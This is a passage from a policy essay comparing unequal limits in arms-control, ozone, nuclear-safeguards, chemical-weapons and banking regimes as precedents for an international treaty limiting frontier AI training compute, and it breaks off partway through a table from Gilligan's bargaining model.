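New START required the United States to make most of the cuts. Besides the warhead ceiling, the treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When it took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 of these and 1,800 warheads. Russia had 521 and 1,537, so it was already below both ceilings and could have added missiles. The Senate had approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. The United States gained inspections of Russian bases, and it kept many warheads in storage that it could put back on its missiles. But the treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had far more, and American critics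 kept objecting to this omission.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected the offer, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months have passed, and according to the Arms Control Association there are still no negotiations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a new era of arms control that includes China.

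### When a trade can replace equality

In both unequal agreements, the side with the lower ceiling had an advantage elsewhere. Japan got a freeze on American bases, and the United States had its bombers and MIRVs. Japan's advantage was more secure because the base freeze was in the treaty and lasted as long as the ratio did, while the American lead in MIRVs was outside the agreement and would last only until the Soviet Union caught up. A government that accepts a lower ceiling should want its compensation written into the agreement and lasting as long as the ceiling does.

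A government also has to defend the deal at home, where a single pair of numbers is much easier to understand than a comparison of battleships with island bases. Tomosaburo Kato recognized this problem before he signed, and Jackson used it to attack Nixon's deal. The Vladivostok formula is a practical answer because it sets equal totals for both sides and handles the trades in the counting rules.

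Whether a rival could reach equality without a treaty also matters. The Soviet Union and the United States could each afford 2,400 launchers, so neither could hope to hold the other to a lower number for long. Japan in 1922 could not have matched the American fleet, so it gave up less than it might seem by accepting a ceiling of 60% of the American level. If the weaker side is catching up, it will expect a better offer later, and the stronger side will want to settle early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly expects that what states want from an AI agreement may depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next.

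These are lessons from two sets of rivals, and the American and Soviet arsenals were unusually well matched.

### China and the third ceiling

China is catching up from much further behind than Japan was. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. With round figures of 600 and 5,000, the possible rules for a three-way treaty look like this:

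| Rule | United States and Russia, each | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling at the higher level | 5,000, no cut | 5,000, room to grow eightfold |
| Equal ceiling at the lower level | 600, a cut of 88% | 600, no cut |
| Freeze at present numbers | 5,000 | 600 |
| Everyone cuts by half | 2,500 | 300 |
| The Washington ratio of 5:5:3 | 5,000 | 3,000, room to grow fivefold |

China has 12% as many nuclear warheads as the United States, so even the 60% ratio that offended Japan's admirals in the Washington Naval Treaty would allow China far more warheads than it has now. New START's ceiling of 1,550 counted only deployed strategic warheads, but it was still more than twice China's whole stockpile.

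The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone would limit American forces while China expands its own. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. American planners also worry about deterring Russia and China at the same time. They would find it hard to accept an equal ceiling for all three countries, because it would permit China's build-up and leave the United States facing two arsenals as large as its own.

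Beijing replies that its arsenal is far smaller. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) says it has long used this argument to resist formal talks. It wants the two largest powers to cut first. In 2020 its chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would happily join if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. So China objects to a freeze or proportional cuts, which would make its inferiority permanent, but not to equality in principle. Inspections are also a problem, because a small force survives partly by being hard to find, and showing inspectors where the missiles are would help an attacker.

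Each side has a fair objection to the other's preferred rule. But China's case gets weaker as its arsenal grows, because it was content with a few hundred warheads for decades and now has to explain why it needs a thousand.

Russia adds a demand of its own. According to RT en Español's *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, Moscow wants any new agreement to take account of NATO's combined arsenals, which include roughly 500 British and French warheads. That is the old Soviet claim from 1972. Suppose Russia insisted on matching all three NATO powers together, and the United States insisted on matching Russia and China together. With U, R, C and B for the American, Russian, Chinese and combined British and French totals, the two demands are

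R ≥ U + B and U ≥ R + C

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ B + C, which is true only if Britain, France and China all disarm. Otherwise, at least one government would have to accept fewer weapons than its potential enemies have combined.

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and did not commit to limiting their arsenals. The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. China would probably see that as a form of the proportional rule, but it might accept a short freeze, as the United States did in 1972, if it got something in return.

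The treaty could also count more kinds of weapon. China has many medium-range land-based missiles, a class that the United States gave up between 1987 and 2019, so a shared ceiling on all missile launchers with ranges above a few hundred kilometres would start from a much more even balance than a ceiling on warheads. The United States could also limit its missile defences in return for a Chinese limit on warheads. China fears that the few missiles it had left after an American first strike might not get through those defences. There is a precedent for linking the two kinds of limit, since Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the same day as the launcher freeze. But the United States left that treaty in 2002, and Trump is now building a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, which gives China another reason to build more warheads.

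## The case for one goal with different deadlines, as in the ozone treaty

While rivals negotiating ceilings worry about who will end up stronger, governments negotiating environmental treaties argue more about who caused the damage and who can afford to stop. A common solution is to set the same final limit for every party but give poorer ones more time to reach it, and money from richer ones to help. Supporters think this is fair to states that have done little harm, and they expect it to bring in states that would refuse an immediate limit. The inequality is also temporary, unlike the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

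The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The first gases it controlled included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

### Who got more time

The treaty's *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg of the original controlled gases per person per year. A country could qualify when it joined or at any time before 1999. During the delay it had to stay below 0.3 kg per person. Its cuts then started from its average use in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

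That interim cap was generous. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1990, so the cap would have allowed it some 340,000 tonnes a year, when the whole world used roughly a million.

In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, which gave developing countries until 2010. Two years later the industrial countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996, so the gap grew to fourteen years, but both groups still had to stop using CFCs completely.

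### Money and trade

The delay alone did not persuade the two largest developing countries to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. For example, the fund helps pay for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to work without CFCs, but not for the rest of the factory. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* counts 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries by June 2026, 86% of them complete.

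Article 5 also links developing countries' duties to funding. A country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the promised help fell short can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties then cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to decide what to do.

States outside the treaty faced trade bans. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs and ban their import from non-parties, and they could not subsidise exports of CFC factories. The bans gave states a reason to join and discouraged manufacturers from moving to countries that hadn't. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about which of these aims had mattered more.

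A non-party is exempt from the bans if it shows that it keeps to the limits. An AI treaty would need a similar exemption for Taiwan, which is a vital chipmaker but cannot join UN treaties.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* sets a schedule for each group of countries, with limits set as percentages of each country's own baseline.

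| | Most industrial countries | Most developing countries | Ten hot countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| First limit | 90%, from 2019 | 100%, from 2024 | 100%, from 2028 |
| Limit in 2030 | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Limit in 2040 | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| Final limit | 15%, from 2036 | 20%, from 2045 | 15%, from 2047 |

The ten hot countries are India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies. The Ozone Secretariat explains that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in great heat. Russia and four other former Soviet republics also have slightly easier early steps than other industrial countries.

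The final limit on HFCs is only roughly the same for every country. Use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, so countries with later baseline years usually have higher baselines. Developing countries also get a larger addition to their baselines for the older gases that HFCs replace. 2026 is the last baseline year for the ten hot countries, and each extra tonne they use this year raises their baseline by a third of a tonne. An AI agreement that set limits as a share of past computing would create the same incentive to use more before the limits begin.

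The groups also do not follow wealth very closely. Qatar, one of the richest countries per person, has until 2047 to complete its cuts, and China, the largest producer of HFCs, is still in the developing group.

### What the ozone treaty achieved

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has 198 parties. By October 2026, 175 of them had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). After the parties met in November, the Ozone Secretariat reported that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. In developing countries, they began to fall a year before those countries' first limit applied.

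The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. According to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials and space debris could together delay full recovery by up to a decade.

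Developing countries accepted lasting limits in return for funding that donors renegotiate every three years, so the money is less secure than the limits. For 2027–2029 the parties gave the fund $695 million, of which $360 million is new. Their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that the previous three-year budget was $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions, so new money has fallen by nearly a third. The shortfall may be less serious than it looks, because the parties noted that a significant amount of the last budget had gone unspent.

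### Do different deadlines work elsewhere?

The Montreal Protocol combined a delay, a fund and trade bans, and it was also helped by chemical companies soon finding substitutes for CFCs. One success cannot show which of these mattered most. Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, looked for a pattern across 23 environmental regimes. Experts had divided the regimes into 172 phases and parts and coded their rules and results. Castro's regressions controlled for factors such as how well governments understood the problem and how far their interests clashed.

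| Outcome | Estimated effect of having separate classes of members | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant states that join | 7 to 13 percentage points higher | Never significant |
| Average time to ratify | 2.4 to 4.4 years shorter | Weak, and only in some models |
| Compliance | 15% more likely in a typical agreement | Significant in most models |
| Solving the problem | 30% less likely in a typical agreement | Weak, and only in some models |

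Easier duties could explain both the better compliance and the weaker results, if the classes come with them. But negotiators may also create classes when a problem is already hard to solve, in which case the classes would not have caused the poor results.

Delays and similar concessions on timing never had a significant effect of their own. Financial support had clearer effects on joining. Agreements that covered states' compliance costs became law in member states 4.7 years sooner on average, and agreements that paid for developing countries to attend negotiations had membership rates 17.5 percentage points higher. These results are consistent with China and India joining the Montreal Protocol only after the parties agreed on a fund. However, agreements that covered compliance costs also had worse compliance in one model, which Castro could not explain.

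Castro's evidence is suggestive at best. The regressions used between 66 and 108 observations, many of them from the same regimes, and the measure of success is expert opinion. Failing to find an effect in such a small sample does not show that delays are useless.

Castro also suggests limiting the damage from separate classes by defining them with a measurable test, so that states move up automatically. The 0.3 kg rule was such a test, although states could qualify only until 1999. The later dates for the ten hot countries instead apply to a fixed list.

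### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrial countries and none for developing countries. It set no date for China or India to accept limits later. The US Senate had voted 95–0 that July against any agreement without commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the treaty. China became the largest emitter about a decade later. In 2011 China, India and three other Asian governments still wanted industrial countries to "take the lead in undertaking deep binding emission reductions", in a submission that Castro quotes.

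When a treaty gives some states more time without setting a deadline, as the Kyoto Protocol did, those states have a reason to defend their exemption and the states bound by limits have a reason to leave.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the two lists and let each state choose its own target. This drew in many states, but their targets are too weak to meet the agreement's own goal. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate conference, counts 167 parties with new national plans. It projects about 2.6°C of warming if they carry out those plans in full, while the goal is well below 2°C. The draft cites projections of more than 4°C before the agreement, so the plans may have helped. But self-chosen limits would be a poor way to prevent a single catastrophic training run, because a government could set its limit above anything it wanted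 to do.

### Would a later deadline be safe for AI?

The parties to the ozone treaty can estimate the harm from a delay. If a country uses e tonnes of CFCs a year and stops T years late, it adds about e × T tonnes to the total. Other countries can partly make up for this by cutting faster.

Parties to the ozone treaty also have time to catch violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although every party should have stopped making it by 2010. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The treaty survived several years of undetected cheating, though the ozone layer recovered more slowly as a result.

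A project that could cause a catastrophe is different. If it carries an independent risk p each year, the chance of disaster over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the risk of disaster is 1% a year, a ten-year delay brings a total risk of about 10%, and faster cuts elsewhere cannot undo a disaster once it has happened.

Ten years is also a very long time in AI. A follower whose largest training run is 10^23 FLOP, and grows 3.5-fold a year, would match this year's largest runs in a little over six years. A delayed ceiling would therefore be a dangerous concession to a follower with enough chips to sustain that growth. Without those chips, the delay would do no harm, but it would also be worth very little to the follower.

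An interim cap like the Montreal Protocol's would not solve this, because the treaty would still permit training runs as large as the loosest limit allows. A per-person test would make even less sense, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous whatever the country's population.

Defenders of the ozone approach could reply that the biggest users of ozone-depleting chemicals went first. If the United States and China accepted a ceiling now and other states followed three years later, most of the immediate risk would disappear. This is a good reason not to wait until every country is ready. But companies could move their training to countries with later deadlines, so the United States and China would have to keep chips from those countries in the meantime. Those countries would then get little benefit from the extra time they were promised.

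Different deadlines are easier to justify for triggers. A country with no large data centres could take several years to set up a regulator, train inspectors and begin routine reporting, as long as the ceiling applied from the first day.

### Paying for restraint with access

Financial help and trade bans are easier to copy than the ten-year delay. Trade bans would probably be stronger for AI chips than they were for CFCs, since far fewer countries can make the chips.

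Helping countries comply is more complicated for AI than it was for ozone. The ozone fund paid factories to use substitutes that did the same job without destroying ozone. A fund that gave countries AI chips would add to their ability to train a forbidden model. Access to models over the internet, or to computing in monitored data centres, would be safer and cheaper. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the ozone fund's $965 million budget for 2024–2026 would have bought about 31,000 chips, or roughly 215 for each of the 144 countries it has helped.

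An AI treaty should also leave out the ozone treaty's rule that excuses a country when funding falls short. Otherwise, a state that did not receive an expected payment from donors could claim the right to exceed the ceiling. The parties could instead make aid depend on compliance.

Developing countries have asked for access and money, but mostly without offering limits in return. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 backed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai call for an international "financing window" to build AI capacity and for contracts that do not lock countries into one supplier. They note that Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. In their view, representation matters less than the ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets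 and get computing power.

Cai and Guan also want "phased governance pathways" for states with little capacity, similar to the ozone treaty's delay. But their main recommendations do not include a ceiling on training in exchange for help. They stress how much developing countries differ. Most African Union members put development first, while India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want more control over their own technology.

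Countries would therefore want very different amounts of compensation for agreeing. A country with no prospect of training a model at 10^24 FLOP would lose almost nothing by giving up the right to do so, and might accept cheap access to good models in return. The Emirates, which has already trained a model above that level, would be giving up something it wants.

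## The case for limits that follow the activity and not the state

The ozone treaty's approach still requires negotiators to put every country on a list. They could instead write a rule that applies to an activity above a stated size, wherever it takes place. A state takes on duties when its companies or laboratories cross the threshold, and loses those duties if they stop. Signing would require almost nothing of most states, and the few with duties could not complain that the text singles them out. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) applies the idea to AI: "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them." He thinks rivals can negotiate such rules because the rules treat American, Chinese and European models identically.

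A rule follows the activity only if a state's duties change when its conduct does. Leaving out the names of states is not enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state names no country, but no new state has been able to qualify since 1967, whatever it has done.

### Nuclear material by the kilogram

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of material with which making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

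These amounts determine how closely inspectors look, because the aim is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity. They do not limit what a state may own. Japan, for example, has more than 40 tonnes of plutonium. Inspectors time their visits by how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The Agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A store of separated plutonium therefore needs far more visits than a store of natural uranium, whichever non-nuclear-weapon state it is in.

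States with very little nuclear material can adopt a lighter arrangement called the small quantities protocol. A state qualifies if it has no nuclear facility and holds less than certain amounts, including one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. Under the original text of 1974, it reports its imports and exports once a year but does not have to declare what it already has or admit inspectors. The Agency therefore cannot check whether the state still qualifies. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is one significant quantity, so a state could hold almost that much without declaring it.

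The IAEA's governing board was discussing this weakness in June 2005 when Saudi Arabia signed a protocol. The Arms Control Association reported that the IAEA was then investigating Saudi Arabia, among others, as a possible customer of the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan. In September the board revised the text to require a full declaration and allow inspections. By then, according to the IAEA, protocols were in force with 76 states, and each had to agree to change its own. In 2024 fifteen states still had the old version, and the IAEA could not draw a safeguards conclusion for any of them. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol at the end of that year.

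An AI agreement would probably also excuse countries with few chips from most of its duties. The small quantities protocol suggests that the agreement should still let inspectors visit them, since a country with no declared data centres would be a good place to hide one.

### Inspecting the plant or the country

For twenty years the Agency inspected facility by facility, so similar reactors got similar treatment in all countries with the same type of agreement. Inspectors spent much of their time in Canada, Germany and Japan, which had large civilian industries. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme away from the sites they had been visiting.

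The Agency began to evaluate each country as a whole. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood, a former Agency lawyer, explains that this allowed inspectors to visit a country's power reactors once a year instead of four times if they were satisfied that it had no hidden plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The Agency later planned to tailor inspections for every state under what it called the "state-level concept".

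Two identical reactors could now get different numbers of inspections because they were in different countries. In 2012 a group of states led by Russia objected. They feared the Agency would make political and subjective judgments about countries, and they questioned whether its staff could do this without the board's approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) adds that governments wanted to know which states the approach would cover. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), the safeguards expert Tariq Rauf gives two other reasons for distrust: the Agency was using intelligence it could not independently verify, and much of the push for the new approach came from the United States.

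The IAEA (2014) replied that it would use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that no state would have new obligations. It tailors inspections using six factors that it calls objective. Some are objective, such as which nuclear plants a state has, but others, such as how well the state cooperates, leave more room for opinion. Rockwood found Russia's campaign surprising because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state and does not have the kind of agreement at issue.

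The dispute was still going on at the treaty's 2026 review conference, where Russia's delegate, in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, called the tailored approach "merely an experiment" until the board decides on it. The EU supports the approach, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

Tailoring does make inspection less uniform, as the objectors say. But under strictly uniform rules, inspectors went where the declared plutonium was, while Iraq's secret programme was elsewhere. Inspectors looking for undeclared activity have to decide which countries to search, and they cannot do that by applying a threshold. An AI agreement would face the same problem with hidden computing clusters.

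### Chemicals by the gram and the tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Its Verification Annex sets yearly amounts above which a site must declare its work, and usually higher amounts above which it can expect routine inspection.

| Schedule | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
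|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little use except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | Above 100 g for medical or other research; any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | All declared sites |
| 2: some industrial use | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
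| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

Each state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may use them only for research, medicine and protection.

The amounts depend on how much of a chemical industry uses as well as how dangerous it is. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, and thirty tonnes of it could kill a great many people. But plastics manufacturers use phosgene in huge quantities, so a threshold of a few kilograms would have covered far more sites than inspectors could visit.

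The convention also limits how many inspections a country has to accept. For Schedule 3 plants and most other chemical plants together, the yearly maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can get up to eight inspections, or one for every 12 or 13 sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can get only 20, or one for every 50. The limit clearly favours the countries with the largest chemical industries, although the convention does not name them.

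### Banks too important to fail

Stauffacher's preferred model for AI is banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and left most other banking rules to each country.

The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors meet, identifies these banks with a score. It measures a bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks under five headings: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. With s₁ to s₅ for the five shares,

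score = 10,000 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

A bank with a 1.3% share under every heading scores 130, the cut-off. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores lower if they judge its failure would do similar damage.

Banks on the list must fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The extra requirement starts at 1% of risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more) and has so far reached 2.5% for the highest scores. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 2.5% requirement needs another $25 billion. The 2024 list had 29 banks, including eight American and five Chinese, but none from India, Africa or Latin America. Banks can also leave the list, as Royal Bank of Scotland did in 2018 after shrinking in the years following its 2008 rescue.

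Because the score is a share of a total, the cut-off rises automatically as the banking system grows. An AI trigger could work the same way, for example by covering any developer with more than 5% of the world's training compute. It would continue to cover the leading developers without a yearly vote on the number. But a share would not work as a ceiling, because all developers could grow at the same rate without any of them reaching it.

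Banking is a less reassuring precedent on safety. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, yet it needed an emergency takeover in March 2023. Its customers had lost confidence in it, which the capital rules did not measure.

### A legal trigger in Europe

The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It also has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Scholefield and colleagues treat the EU threshold as a precedent for international agreements.

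The law applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But it does not cover models that companies keep off the EU market, or AI solely for military use. A developer's duties therefore depend on where it sells the model as well as on the model's size, and a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training would have to go further.

### The conditional treaty of 2025

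In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would cover public and private developers, and ideally military models too. It would use a compute threshold as a trigger, but they do not propose a number. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold, and could add measures other than compute.

Public auditors would examine any model above the threshold several times during its development. They could inspect its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and procedures for managing risk. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause.

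Unlike several earlier proposals, the treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge, for example, suggested allowing only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and banning all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The auditors could also ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. Nuclear regulators already use such levels, and the American goal for reactors is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly so well, and the UK's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. A strict auditor might never be convinced, in which case the trigger would work as a ceiling.

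### The three layers of 2026

Stauffacher's proposal, published in July 2026, would put only the most capable AI under binding international rules, which would cover loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. A second, voluntary layer would include shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents. Everything else would stay with national governments, including rules on data, content and ordinary uses of AI.

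The binding rules would apply to models that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and have shown abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Some national rules are already close to that range. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by a Geneva security institute, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both use a marker near 10^26, and that a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar one.

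The range matters because a threshold of 10^26 would cover this year's largest training runs, while 10^27 would cover nothing for about another year. The paper also gives much more detail about which models the rules would cover than about what their developers would have to do.

The capability test, read literally, can also exempt a dangerous model because an earlier one was equally dangerous. Suppose an American model is the first that can help someone design a dangerous virus. The rules apply to it because it is well beyond the state of the art. If a Chinese or French company trains an equally dangerous model a year later, the rules don't apply, because that model only matches the state of the art. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this and fit Stauffacher's principle better.

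He expects most countries to refuse binding rules that look like "pulling up the ladder", so he would combine the rules with access to the technology. Richer countries and development banks would help other countries adapt open models to local needs, share regional computing centres and pay for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

### Is the threshold neutral?

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and only American and Chinese developers have crossed it. If crossing it triggers audits and delays, only those developers face them, and a French company faces neither until it crosses the threshold too. If the threshold is instead a ceiling that exempts existing models, it protects the American and Chinese developers' lead.

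Those who set a threshold know which developers are already above it. American officials have long complained that EU digital rules fall mainly on American companies, and many of the models above 10^25 FLOP are American. The EU can fairly reply that the companies building the largest models create most of the risk, and that a European developer above the threshold has the same duties. That reply works for a threshold that triggers duties, because more developers become subject to them as they grow, but it is much weaker for a ceiling, which those behind would experience as a permanent limit on catching up, whether or not the text named them.

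### Who measures, and who moves the threshold

| Design | Who measures | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear significant quantities | States keep accounts and international inspectors check them | The Agency, in practice with its members' support |
| Chemical schedules | Companies report through their governments and international inspectors visit some sites | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if any of them objects |
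| Systemically important banks | Banks report to national supervisors | The Basel Committee |
| EU trigger | Developers, with checks by the Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object |
| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes and private auditors | Safety institutes |
| Three layers | Left open | A UN scientific panel |

Under the conditional treaty, each safety institute might be able to examine only models developed in its own country, because governments would not let foreigners see the most sensitive details. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, so the United States and China would each rely on the other's reports about the other's models. MIRI's draft avoids this by placing inspectors from both countries at the training site. Developers would hand over code and an estimate of the FLOP, and could protect their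 data by having inspectors read it on site. The American and Chinese governments could trust the result more, but all other states would have to rely on those two governments.

Changes to a threshold can be slow even when the need is obvious. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took until November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's new scientific panel on AI review the compute threshold on a fixed timetable. The panel currently assesses evidence without prescribing policy, so governments would have to give it more authority or vote on its advice themselves.

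*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI treaty could leave its numbers to a separate document, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of safeguards to agreements with the IAEA. This makes changes legally easier, but the IAEA's main significant quantities have stayed the same since at least 1980. For its own purposes, the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, which makes the number a political issue at an agency short of money. A lower AI threshold would also mean more inspections, so the states paying for them could block the change by refusing to raise the budget.

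## Does a stricter common limit cost members?

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether stricter treaties attract fewer members, and the answer depends partly on how the harm from an activity spreads. Negotiators often assume that they must choose between depth and breadth, that is, between a strict treaty with few members and a loose one with many. If they are right, a low ceiling on AI training would drive away the governments that most want to train large models, and softer limits might be the only way to keep them in.

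### The voting argument

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, recommended that treaties begin with a few states committed to deep cooperation and admit others later, as they become willing to accept it. Otherwise, reluctant founding members pull the common standard towards what they prefer.

Gilligan's 2004 paper *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* illustrates its model with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. State 1 wants the least pollution and state 11 the most, and they vote on one level for all members. Under majority rule, they choose the level that the middle state prefers. The middle state is state 6 if all eleven join but state 3 if only the first five do, so the smaller treaty is stricter.

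A stricter treaty does not necessarily reduce pollution more. Suppose state 1 prefers a pollution level of 1, state 2 a level of 2, and so on up to state 11, and the treaty sets a ceiling, so states already below it can stay where they are.

| | Ceiling | Total pollution | Largest polluter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | 66 | 11 |
| The first five states join | 3 | 63 | 11 |
| All eleven join | 6 | 51 | 6 |

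The small treaty's ceiling is half as high, but only states 4 and 5 have to change anything, and the worst polluters are not members. Under the large treaty, state 11 would have to cut its pollution almost in half because it lost a vote, but a government that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign. Gilligan therefore replaced the vote with bargaining.

### Letting each state have its own level

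Gilligan's main point is that the trade-off between strict limits and wide membership arises from making every member adopt the same limit. Suppose two states care about clean water and a third does not. The third wants to pollute more itself but gains nothing if the other two do, so the treaty could give it a looser limit without loosening the limit for the others.

In his model, each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its loss is

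(x − z)² + w × (the sum of the squares of the other states' levels)

Here x is the state's actual level, z is its preferred level, and w measures how much it minds the others' pollution. Gilligan sets w at 1.

The states bargain in rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen state proposes a list of members and a pollution level for each. If any invited state refuses, everyone goes on polluting and a new round begins. If all accept, they keep to their levels unless one cheats. The others then return to their preferred levels for a while as punishment. The proposer has to make signing at least as attractive as waiting for a better offer, and complying at least as attractive as cheating, and it normally offers no more than that.

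Gilligan proves that the resulting treaty includes every state and that an extra member never loosens the limits of the states that accepted the proposal. In his numerical example, four states prefer a level of 1 and State 5 prefers 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

| | No treaty | All five join | Treaty without State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
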